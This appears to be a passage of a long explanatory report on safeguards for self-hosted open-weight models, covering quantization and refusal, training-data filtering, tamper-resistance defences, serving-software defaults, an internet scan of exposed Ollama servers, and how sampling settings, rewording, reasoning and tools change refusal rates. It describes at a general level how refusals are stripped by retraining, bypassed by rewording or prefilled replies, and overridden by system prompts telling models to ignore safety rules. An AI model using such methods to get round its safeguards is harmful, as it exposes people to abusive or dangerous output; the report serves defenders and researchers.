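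In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six models with less compressed versions. In nine of the copies, refusal fell by 12 to 68 percentage points although text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of a Llama model with one billion weights, where one quality score rose by more than eight points. A deployer who checked only the quality of its writing would have missed the loss of refusals.

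The compression method mattered a great deal. Much of the software for running models at home uses the GGUF file format, while AWQ and GPTQ are two widely used methods for reducing models to 4 bits.

| Compressed copies that Kadadekar tested | Number | Refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality held | Largest change in refusal, according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 4 to 8 bits | 22 | 0 | 2.7 points |
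| GGUF, 2 or 3 bits | 12 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

This is fairly reassuring for people who run a 4-bit GGUF file at home, though Kadadekar rejected one of the six 4-bit GGUF copies after the full set of safety checks. The largest models had about 7 billion weights and all the requests were in English, so the results in the table may not hold for bigger models or other languages.

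Kaya tested three models with 3 or 4 billion weights and found smaller changes, in opposite directions. A 4-bit copy of a Llama model complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it was no better at recognising harm. A 4-bit copy of a Qwen model produced harmful content more often than the original, but only when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. In that test, an AI judge found harmful content in 24.2% of the copy's replies and 18.0% of the original's. The third model showed no clear change, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

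Kaya then tested whether any change of the same size would have done this. Random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors, had an average effect close to zero, and reversing the real rounding errors reversed the effect. So the outcome depends on which way each weight is rounded. This differs between methods and models, which may be why the studies disagree. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of a 3-billion-weight Llama model refused over 20 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's 4-bit copy of what appears to be the same model refused more often. The two studies also used different prompts.

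Refusal usually depends more on the model than on how it is compressed. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models on harmful medical requests. At 16 bits, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. Compression caused a smaller change than that in every model, although two lost a substantial part of their refusals at 4 bits.

Quantization therefore doesn't reliably remove a model's refusals or preserve them. A developer's published refusal rates apply to the file the developer tested, so a deployer who relies on those refusals needs to test the compressed file that will run, especially if a stranger made it. Kaya also cites research showing that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

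### Filtering the training data

If later training changes how a model behaves but not what it knows, a developer who wants a lasting safeguard can try to keep the model from learning a dangerous subject by removing documents on it before the main training run. Someone who later strips out the refusals would then have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless questions on related topics as a stand-in for that knowledge. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.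 They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and some on all of it.

The filtered models performed about as well as the others on unrelated subjects and much worse on the dangerous one. They still resisted relearning that subject after the researchers retrained them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the material that had been removed. The best defences that developers add after the main training run failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

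The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't much by ordinary standards. One attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The researchers suspect that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding the right text to train on, since the public dataset they used, along with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to build. The filtered models could also answer questions about the dangerous subject when given a relevant scientific abstract. A self-hosted filtered model that can search the web or a folder of documents may therefore be able to answer such questions despite the filtering.

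Partly filtering the training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biological knowledge and cut the amount of text in several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction in biology data, and found that the two did about equally well on biology.

Removing individual tokens from training data can work much better than removing whole documents, as earlier researchers did. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model could have matched their largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Restoring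 the missing knowledge after token filtering also took 13 times as much text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", later training meant to erase a subject.

These models were much smaller than the ones people worry about, but filtering had a greater effect as model size increased. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend in models of protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins without reducing their performance on others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

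### Does filtering suit sensitive content?

All of these successes involve specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but neither a person nor a model needs such knowledge to write most sensitive content, such as insults, threats and sex scenes.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this difference on models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. The filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect this is because general tendencies, such as being abusive or trying to help with whatever the user asks, don't depend on precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

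Attackers would also have little trouble finding pornography or racist abuse to train on. The internet has an enormous supply of both, and anyone who wanted to put this material back into a filtered model could collect it in an afternoon. Suitable documents on engineering a virus, by contrast, are rare and hard for a layperson to judge.

Filtering the training data may also not stop a model from producing prohibited material by combining lawful parts. A model that learns about sex from adult fiction and about children from ordinary stories could combine the two into text that is illegal in some countries, even if the developer had removed every example of such text from the training data. Casper and colleagues treat the general problem as unsolved. They point to research in which language models inferred things that no single training document stated, and ask whether unsafe abilities could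 emerge from data that a filter has approved. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts when this will happen.

A developer could guard against such combinations by removing one element from the training data entirely, but then lawful users would lose it too. A model trained without any sexual content would be of little use to a romance novelist or a sexual-health clinic. Rathi and Radford's experiment fairly illustrates what happens to honest users when a developer removes a whole subject. Their filtered models answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

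Filtering toxic text out of training data could also make moderation harder, since a model trained without racist abuse may be poor at detecting it. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond to it properly. They found the opposite with medicine. Models trained with individual tokens removed from their data learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as the unfiltered model. They suggest that an unfamiliar subject is easy to distinguish from a familiar one, while toxic text uses words that also appear throughout the rest of the training data.

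The best candidates for filtering are therefore narrow technical subjects with few lawful uses, such as enhancing a pathogen. Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For hate, sexual material and encouragement of self-harm, filtering may make the worst output somewhat less likely by default, but it probably won't stop someone from retraining the model to produce it.

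### Training a model to resist tampering

Other safeguards aim to protect the refusals themselves, so they would suit sensitive content better. In some, the developer simulates an attack during training, measures how the model's behaviour changes and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would do less damage. In others, the developer disrupts the activations that harmful text produces so that the model can't process a harmful request coherently.

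Dozens of such defences exist, and their developers often report that they withstand thousands of steps of retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure.

In the broadest of these independent tests, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models with about 8 billion weights and then attacked the defended models. Four of the defences made almost no difference on the two models that had already been through safety training. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the harm scores after an attack still averaged at least 0.70.

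The most successful defence, TAR, imitates attacks during training. A version released by its inventors lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended original. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose to run a model that had lost so much accuracy, and an attacker could download a different one.

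The defences did better against mild attacks. When only 2% of the retraining data was harmful and the retraining was short, one defence tuned for these conditions cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might help the company with the support tickets, whose data could include a few bad examples by accident, but it would not stop anyone who sets out to uncensor a model. The results also varied widely between models, and some defended models still lost ability.

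Combining safeguards helps somewhat. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models an added defence that disrupts harmful activations, and the models then failed to use dangerous biology even when given the answer. The combined safeguards stopped working when the researchers retrained the model and then gave it the relevant text, and nothing prevents someone from doing both on a private machine.

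### Testing altered copies before release

A developer can't prevent people from altering an open-weight model, but it can test before release what an altered copy could do. It removes the refusals itself, tries to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field, and compares the result with what is already available. If the altered copy is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private.

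OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one version to comply with unsafe requests, search the web and solve biology problems, and another to break into practice computer systems. In biology, the altered model slightly beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. o3 was already below OpenAI's "High" capability level, at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the model.

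Part of OpenAI's case was that other open-weight models already did about as well on most of the biology tests. But OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. A more basic problem is that if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one released, small increases in danger can add up to a large one that no developer had to justify.

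In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had published results from adversarial retraining before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of multilingual open models, describes a similar practice. The developers remove refusals from a copy of every version they are considering for release, then test the copy and give outside evaluators access to it. They also examine each version by hand, and a bad result can block the release.

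It isn't clear how hard a developer has to try when testing what an altered model can do. A test sets only a lower limit, because someone else may later find a better method or connect the model to tools that did not exist at the time. The developer has perhaps a few weeks for testing and cannot withdraw the model after publishing the weights, while an attacker has years to work on them.

Tests of this kind would tell developers little about most sensitive content. OpenAI tested for dangerous ability in biology and cybersecurity, where it was unclear whether the model was capable enough to help. But almost any fluent model can write sexual stories or racist abuse once its refusals are gone. It would be more useful for developers to publish how well a model's refusals survive ordinary retraining and compression, which many deployers do without intending to remove refusals.

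## What serving software checks and what it leaves to the operator

The popular programs for serving self-hosted models manage memory, queues and network connections, and pass on whatever text the model produces. Every request and reply passes through them, so they could in principle catch what the model's own refusals miss. Three of the best known are llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on ordinary computers; Ollama, which makes it easy to download and start a model; and vLLM, which serves many users at once, usually from data-centre processors.

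### From request to reply

Suppose the relative who installed gpt-oss on the shop's computer has now built the website for other shopkeepers. A visitor types a question, and the website passes it to the serving software over a network connection.

The software may first check for an API key, a long password that one program sends to another with each request. If the website uses the same key for everybody, the key authenticates the website but not the shopkeeper who wrote the request.

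The software then reads the request's settings, such as the maximum length of the reply, and can reject a request that would use too much memory. It applies the chat template and turns the text into tokens. When the request reaches the front of the queue, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is and the software picks one, repeating until the reply is complete. The software turns the tokens back into text, often sending it in pieces as the model produces it.

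The operator can most easily check a request before the software applies the chat template, while the visitor's question is still separate from the operator's instructions. A response check has to come between the model and the visitor. If the software sends the reply in pieces, the operator can hold them all back until the check is complete, which makes the visitor wait, or check each piece as it arrives, in which case the visitor may read part of a bad answer before the check stops the rest.

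An operator can log messages at any stage. A log on the website can link a message to an account, but a log in the serving software may record only that the website sent it.

Some features of serving software can limit content even though they weren't designed for moderation. llama.cpp can force a model's output to follow a fixed format. If the shop's application accepts only one of five product categories as a reply, the reply can't contain a threat or a sex scene. A format that allows free text doesn't provide this protection. llama.cpp can also separate a model's reasoning from its answer, but the application still has to hide the reasoning from visitors.

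### What is on by default

| | Ollama | llama.cpp's server | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections accepted by default | From the same machine | From the same machine | Some internal services may accept connections from any network the machine is on |
| API key | Not required for local use | Optional, none set by default | Optional, and protects only part of the server |
| Examples of limits on use | Rejects requests once 512 are waiting | No limit on the length of a reply by default | Limits the size of media files and the number of replies per request |
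| Check for sensitive content | None described | None described | None described |

By default, Ollama sensibly accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Other computers can't reach the model, so it matters little that Ollama requires no authentication for local use. This becomes a problem when the operator opens the server to other machines, because doing so doesn't turn on a key or login requirement.

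The documentation makes it fairly easy to open a server to outsiders. Ollama's sample configuration for running behind a web server forwards requests without requiring a login. llama.cpp's example for running its server in a container accepts connections on every network interface. That is common practice with containers, but an operator who copies the example needs a firewall or something similar to keep strangers out. llama.cpp also provides a chat page by default, so a stranger who finds an open server may not need to write a program to use it.

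llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells operators not to use the server if they must expose the model to an untrusted network. An operator who reads only the installation guide could easily miss this.

vLLM's API key has a different weakness. According to vLLM's *Security* page, the key protects some addresses on the server and leaves others open, including one that gives the same access to the model. Other unprotected addresses can let a caller pause the server or even change the weights. If an operator attaches a content check only to the main address, a stranger who can reach the others can simply go around it.

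vLLM therefore advises operators to use a reverse proxy, a separate server that stands in front of the model and decides which requests to let through. The proxy can block every address that users don't need, ask for a login, limit the number of requests and keep a log. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* likewise recommends a reverse proxy or load balancer for encryption and user authorisation. A content check could go there too, provided that nobody can reach the model by another route.

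Most of this advice is about keeping out intruders and protecting data. For example, llama.cpp's policy recommends filtering inputs to remove malicious scripts and code. A customer with a valid key who asks for an illegal story in plain words and at a reasonable length would pass all of these checks.

### The same weights on a hosted service

Ollama also runs open-weight models on its own computers, so a developer can use the same software with either a local or a hosted model. Ollama requires an API key for direct access to the hosted models. It can link the key to an account, and the customer can revoke the key.

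Ollama says that it doesn't see prompts or data when a model runs locally. When it hosts the model, it says it processes prompts and replies to provide the service but doesn't store or log them. It keeps basic account information and limited usage data, neither of which includes what people wrote.

Moving a model to a hosted service therefore adds a company that knows something about its customers and could cut them off, but it doesn't necessarily add the kind of monitoring OpenAI applies to its own chatbots. A company that doesn't store conversations can't search past ones for suspicious patterns, although it could still run a classifier on each message as it passes through.

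A developer who replaces a closed hosted chatbot with a hosted open-weight model may have to change little more than an address and a model name, because vLLM, llama.cpp and many other services accept requests in OpenAI's format. With so little to change, the developer could easily forget to ask what the new provider checks.

### How everyone can assume that someone else moderates

The company that makes a model decides what the model learns to refuse and publishes advice about using it. The software project provides the code that runs the model. An application developer builds a website, Telegram bot or other product with it, and an operator puts that product on a server and decides who gets access.

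The llama.cpp policy leaves much of the security work to operators. Volunteers maintain the program on what they call a "reasonable-effort basis". They ask operators to isolate models, check inputs and keep different users' data apart, and they don't count problems in these areas as vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. An operator who leaves a server open to the internet therefore can't expect the project to treat the result as a bug. This seems fair for free software that can run thousands of models in settings its maintainers will never see.

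Content filtering can easily be missed because each party expects another to handle it. Suppose a developer builds a companionship app and tests it with a model that still has its refusals. The model declines the worst requests, so the developer adds no filter. An operator installs the app, finds the model too restrictive for adult role-play and switches to an uncensored copy. The operator takes the app's login page, age box and polished interface as signs that its developer has dealt with safety. The model's original maker has advised developers to add their own safeguards and does not know that the app exists.

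Each of these people has made a fairly natural assumption, and the app now has no content controls. Only the operator, who knew the model had changed, could have noticed. The operator therefore seems the best person to have final responsibility for moderation, even if others are better at building it.

Still, many operators are hobbyists or small businesses who can't be expected to design a moderation system. Application developers could help by including request and response checks that are on by default. Most programmers who use uncensored models take whichever one is easiest to install, so operators would probably keep a good default too. Developers could at least state that an app relies on the model's own refusals and warn against changing the model without retesting.

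### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

Many operators have left their servers open to anyone. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which maps devices on the internet, to look for Ollama servers that strangers could reach. SentinelLABS's January 2026 report, *Silent Brothers*, covers 293 days of scanning and 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different machines running Ollama in 130 countries.

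These hosts weren't all online at once. The researchers saw 36% of them only once and saw about 23,000 (13%) more than 100 times. Those 23,000 accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. SentinelLABS calls these observations activity, but they measure how often the scanner found a host, not how much anyone used the model on it, so a server that nobody used all year could look very active.

China had about 30% of the exposed hosts and the United States just over 20%, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. The number in people's homes is less clear. SentinelLABS found 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, but a broader classification put 32% in its telecom and residential group and another 32% with the largest cloud companies. The researchers couldn't classify 16% or 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

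The most common models were from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. Of the formats the researchers saw, compressed or uncompressed, 72% used 4 bits per weight. This is consistent with people running ordinary models on modest hardware, but the family name isn't enough to tell whether someone has removed a model's refusals.

At least 201 hosts, about one in 870 of those scanned, had system prompts with standard wording that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number of servers set up to avoid refusals must be higher, because the researchers could find only prompts that the server returned on request and that matched a standard pattern. They would have missed prompts with unusual wording, and prompts that an application sends with each message, which a scanner can't retrieve from the server beforehand. A model with altered weights doesn't need any such prompt to avoid refusals.

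We also can't tell from the 201 hosts how many operators wanted harmful output. A model package for Ollama can include a system prompt, so some operators may have downloaded the wording without reading it. SentinelLABS is right that the repeated wording suggests a pattern rather than isolated experiments, but a popular download could produce the same pattern. Even with such a prompt, a model with intact refusal training may still refuse.

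An exposed host is even weaker evidence of misuse. The operator may have changed a network setting to reach the model from a phone without realising that anyone else could reach it too. Some hosts aren't real services. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) first found about 21,100 Ollama hosts in a one-day snapshot from September 2025. More than half were in one of Amazon's networks, where over 70% of the hosts offered 49 or more different services. No host at the German company Hetzner offered more than 26. Censys suspected that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. It excluded hosts with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

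Censys then sent two harmless questions to the models on these hosts, and only about 1,500 hosts answered at least one. This suggests that the number of open servers overstates how many will readily generate text for a stranger, though some of the hosts that didn't answer may have been usable but timed out.

SentinelLABS doesn't explain how it dealt with honeypots (decoy servers). These would affect the count of 23,000 persistent hosts most, because decoys usually stay online. The total of 175,108 may also count some machines more than once if their internet addresses changed. I would therefore not treat either figure as a count of careless operators, and the scan doesn't show that 175,000 people were running uncensored models. It does show that exposure is common and sometimes lasts for months.

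### What strangers can do with an open server

Anyone who finds an open server can use its model for free, while the operator pays for the electricity and hardware. SentinelLABS expects this to appeal most to people who need a lot of text, such as spammers and phishers. If the model is uncensored, strangers can also use it to write sexual material, threats or anything else a hosted chatbot would refuse. Because the requests go to the operator's address, the operator may have to explain material that somebody else generated and could face legal consequences.

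At least one attacker has hijacked more than 30 language models and made money from them, according to a Pillar Security report cited by SecurityWeek. That is few compared with 175,108 open servers, but a scan of those servers can't detect most misuse because it doesn't capture the conversations.

SentinelLABS worries more about models that can use tools, which let a model run code or work with other software. It found that 48% of the hosts advertised this ability, and calls the combination of tools, open access and weak authentication the most severe risk in its findings. The percentage probably overstates the immediate danger, because a model that can request a tool can't use it unless an application connects the tool and carries out the request. Where an application does this, a stranger may be able to read company files or trigger real actions just by prompting the model.

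The misuse can be hard to stop even after someone notices it. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server, but nobody has quite the same power over a home computer. SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion", in which a few laboratories make the models everyone depends on, while thousands of scattered operators are accountable for how those models run.

### How private conversations leak

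Many people run a model themselves because they don't want a company to read what they write. Self-hosting keeps prompts from the model's maker, but a badly configured server can expose them to strangers.

The llama.cpp server has a status page, on by default, that shows information about the requests it is handling. In older versions, the page could include users' prompts. The sample output in the February 2026 documentation contains settings and progress but no prompt text, so newer versions probably reveal less. UpGuard, a security company, reported in 2025 on role-play conversations that had leaked from self-hosted models. Such leaks can be especially damaging because people write down fantasies they wouldn't tell anyone they know.

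Even the system prompt can reveal what a server is used for. When Censys asked models about their purpose and instructions, most of the common answers were stock introductions, but one server appeared to run a religious chatbot, and answers from several others described mental health support. Models can invent such answers, but if these are true, an attacker could use them to identify the servers likely to hold the most sensitive conversations.

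Legitimate users of a shared server can also learn about one another's messages. When two requests begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse its work from the first, so the second reply starts sooner. Someone who guesses how another user's message began can test the guess by sending the same opening and timing the response. In research cited by the vLLM project, this timing distinguished right guesses from wrong ones almost perfectly with openings of eight tokens. The attacker has to guess the text first, so the method is better for confirming a suspicion than for discovering unknown text. Operators can prevent reuse across users or groups by giving each one a secret value, but they have to set this up themselves.

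Images carry a more direct risk. An application can label each image with an identifier so that vLLM doesn't have to process the same one twice. If two users send different images with the same identifier, vLLM may answer the second user's question using the first user's image. The vLLM developers recommend using random identifiers that nobody can guess and running a separate copy of the server for each group of users that must be kept separate from the others.

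### Basic controls for an operator

An operator who is the only user can leave the server closed to other machines. If a family or a company needs access, a private network lets its members connect without opening the model to the internet. A firewall should block everything else, including the channels that vLLM uses between machines, which are insecure by default. Testing from outside can confirm that the server is closed. Larger organisations can automate part of this check with Elastic's monitoring rule *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, which looks for outside connections to Ollama every five minutes.

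Each person with access should have their own account. A shared key is better than nothing, but the operator can't revoke one person's access without changing the key for everyone. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, a guide for vLLM, describes a key as basic protection and recommends encrypting the connection as well.

Keys also depend on up-to-date software. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug that let people use vLLM without the key its operator had set. The developers fixed it in version 0.22.0, but operators have to upgrade to get the fix. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reports ten serious flaws in llama.cpp that researchers presented in connection with the 2026 hacker conference. Two of them, both in the server, were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

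Access rules decide what each account may do. The shopkeepers' website only needs to send questions and receive answers, so its reverse proxy can block every other function of the serving software. The operator can also limit how many requests each person sends, and reserve an uncensored model for the few people whose work requires it while giving everyone else an ordinary one. Any checks on requests and responses should sit on the only path to the model, so that users can't avoid them.

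Logging is the hardest part to get right. vLLM has left request logging off by default, which protects privacy but may leave an operator with nothing to examine after a complaint. A complete record of conversations would help the operator investigate but would do serious harm if it leaked. The manual for llama.cpp's *llama-server* lists more detailed logging levels for debugging, and an operator who turns these on should check what the program then saves.

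For most small services, a reasonable compromise is to record the account, the time, the model version and whether a check blocked the message, but not the message itself. The operator could make an exception for blocked messages, keeping their text for a short, fixed period and letting only one or two people read it. With these records, the operator would still miss some abuse that the checks didn't catch. Users should know before they start typing what the operator keeps, who can read it and when it is deleted.

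## How wording and sampling settings affect refusal

On a server with no content checks, the model's own refusals are the only control on what it writes. Serving software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same model can decline a request once and answer it the next time. Seeing the model decline a few bad requests therefore doesn't show that the server is safe. The operator has to measure how often the model refuses on the server people will actually use.

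Rephrasing a request, framing it as fiction or reaching it through a long conversation can turn a refusal into an answer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that one small model complied with 13.1% of harmful requests as originally written and 91.5% after the most effective rewording. Although operators can't control how users write, they can control how the software picks tokens.

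### What temperature does

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice is. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

The sum runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. A high temperature shrinks the differences between scores and gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while a low temperature does the reverse. The formula doesn't work at T=0, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding and always chooses the most probable token.

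Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability 0.99 at T=1, so the odds of a refusal are 99 to 1. Doubling the temperature halves the gap between the scores for the two responses, which takes the square root of the odds. The odds fall to about 9.95 to 1, a probability of about 0.91, so the model complies about once in 11 attempts instead of once in 100.

| Refusal probability at T=1 | With greedy decoding | At T=0.5 | At T=2 |
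|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Always refuses | 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | Always refuses | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | Never refuses | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | Never refuses | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to respond to a request the way it usually does. Refusals therefore become more consistent for requests it usually refuses, but even rarer for those it usually answers.

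In a real reply, the software chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, and a model can refuse in many different words. A higher temperature can therefore lead to an answer, a differently worded refusal or nonsense. Most software also discards the least probable tokens before choosing, and the cut-off rule varies between models.

### How often the same request gets a different response

In *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model received every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. The five runs used different seeds, the numbers that start the software's random choices. An AI judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once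 for 18% to 28% of requests.

Across the four models, the label changed for an average of 24.9% of requests. Many of these changes were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer, and the average falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals.

The stability of the model's decisions also varied greatly with the subject of the request. Larsen called a decision unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. For the Llama model, decisions were unstable for 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests for copyrighted text seem to account for most of that model's unstable decisions. The self-harm result may reassure an operator who is mainly worried about that subject, although 15 requests is a small sample and Larsen sorted them by keyword.

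Decisions became less consistent as the temperature rose. When only the seed varied, an average of 7.8% of requests got more than one label at T=0, compared with 19.4% at T=1.0. But less consistent behaviour is not necessarily more harmful, since full compliance was lowest at T=1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that replies at this temperature may have been less coherent and failed to engage with the harmful request.

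Greedy decoding often produced different replies to the same request, although in theory it should produce the same one every time. The Llama model gave five identical greedy replies to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor's calculations, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The judge also added some instability by giving different labels to identical replies from Qwen 2.5 for nine requests.

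### Whether a higher temperature does more harm

The effect of temperature on harmful output seems to depend on the model and on how far the temperature rises. Latif and colleagues tested one version of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. At temperatures up to 1.0, between 3.0% and 4.1% of its answers to one set of harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6 the text was largely incoherent. One AI judge still classified more answers as unsafe than at low temperatures, while another classified none of the requests as fulfilled.

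*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sampling temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature made all the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that the smaller gpt-oss model, the one on the shop's computer, failed less often at higher temperatures. Its failure rate fell from about 8% at T=0 to about 3% at T=0.8. But Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and at T=0 the model wrote gibberish in 6.1% of replies and harmful text in only 1.3%. The improvement probably came mostly from less gibberish. The other three models in the study changed little between these temperatures.

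At temperatures up to about 1, the choice of model probably affects harmful output more than the temperature does. The risk seems to increase above that, at least while the text remains coherent.

### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

Some operators want a high temperature because it makes text more varied, which is useful for fiction and brainstorming. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the technology company Thoughtworks tested a way to get this variety without losing refusals. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse, and recorded which ones each model refused with greedy decoding. They then generated ten more replies to each prompt at several higher temperatures. When the models were given prompts they had refused with greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of their replies at a temperature of 2.0 were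 still coherent refusals.

Refusals were more reliable at lower temperatures than at 2.0, a setting few operators would use. The Llama model kept between 98.5% and 99.7% of its refusals at T=1.0, depending on the set of prompts, and about 92% at T=2.0. The researchers had to change Llama's cut-off rule because almost every reply at T=2.0 was nonsense with its usual settings. On many servers, raising the temperature that far may just produce unreadable text.

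Refusal-gated decoding begins every reply with a short trial:

1. The serving software processes the prompt and keeps the intermediate calculations in memory.
2. It starts a trial reply with greedy decoding, whatever temperature the operator has set.
3. After each token, it compares the trial with a list of phrases that open refusals.
4. If the trial no longer fits any phrase on the list, the software discards it and writes a new reply at the operator's temperature, reusing the calculations from the first step.
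5. If the trial continues to fit, the software completes it and sends it to the user as the refusal.

For example, a trial that begins with "I" could still become "I cannot help", so the software continues. If the next word is "think", the trial no longer matches any refusal phrase on the list, and the software starts again at the higher temperature. The list combines common refusal phrases with ones the researchers collected from each model's replies to practice prompts. They added a new phrase only if at least 98% of the replies that began with it were refusals.

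With this defence, the models kept 98.3% of their greedy refusals at a temperature of 2.0. When a model doesn't refuse, the trial usually ends after a few tokens, so the defence added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for those prompts. Generating a full greedy reply first preserved about as many refusals but nearly doubled the response time. Another version used the model's activations to predict refusals and skipped the trial when the prediction was confident. This added at most 0.5% to the response time, though for six of the seven models the measurement left out the time needed to make the prediction.

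With the defence, at least 98.1% of the prompts that the model would answer anyway still got an ordinary high-temperature reply. Two methods that screen prompts first preserved a similar share of refusals but lost much of the variety in replies. In one set of prompts, an outside classifier imposed greedy decoding on up to 53% of those that the model would have answered, and a probe that reads the model's activations imposed it on up to 77%.

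The defence helps more when someone asks repeatedly. Without it, at T=2.0, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer in ten attempts, depending on the model. With it, this fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. Most of the remaining failures began with wording that wasn't on the list.

The defence also preserves mistaken refusals, so if a model's greedy reply refuses a harmless question, the user will normally get that refusal at any temperature. It is unclear how well the method works for models that reason before answering, because the researchers turned reasoning off where a model offered it and limited replies to 128 tokens. A trial reply that begins with reasoning wouldn't match a list of opening phrases, so the software would have to check the start of the answer instead.

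### Reasoning and tools

An operator can also change how often a model refuses by turning its reasoning on or off. Latif and colleagues compared the same Qwen3 weights in both modes. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers was higher at all four sizes they tested. It rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion weights, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the one with 8 billion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers also counted unsafe material in the reasoning itself, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. Users of a self-hosted model could see this material if the application shows them the reasoning.

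Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, report a larger difference in smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1, which refused harmful requests well with reasoning off and poorly with it on. They then trained six reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the models failed to refuse fell from 26–67% to 3–7%. This method is mainly useful to developers, since it requires retraining the model.

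Giving a model tools can also change its refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools still represented much of the information about a request's harmfulness, but that this information led to refusals less reliably. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. If the relative connects the shop's model to a stock database, the model may no longer behave as it did when tested as a plain chatbot.

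### Testing the server that people will use

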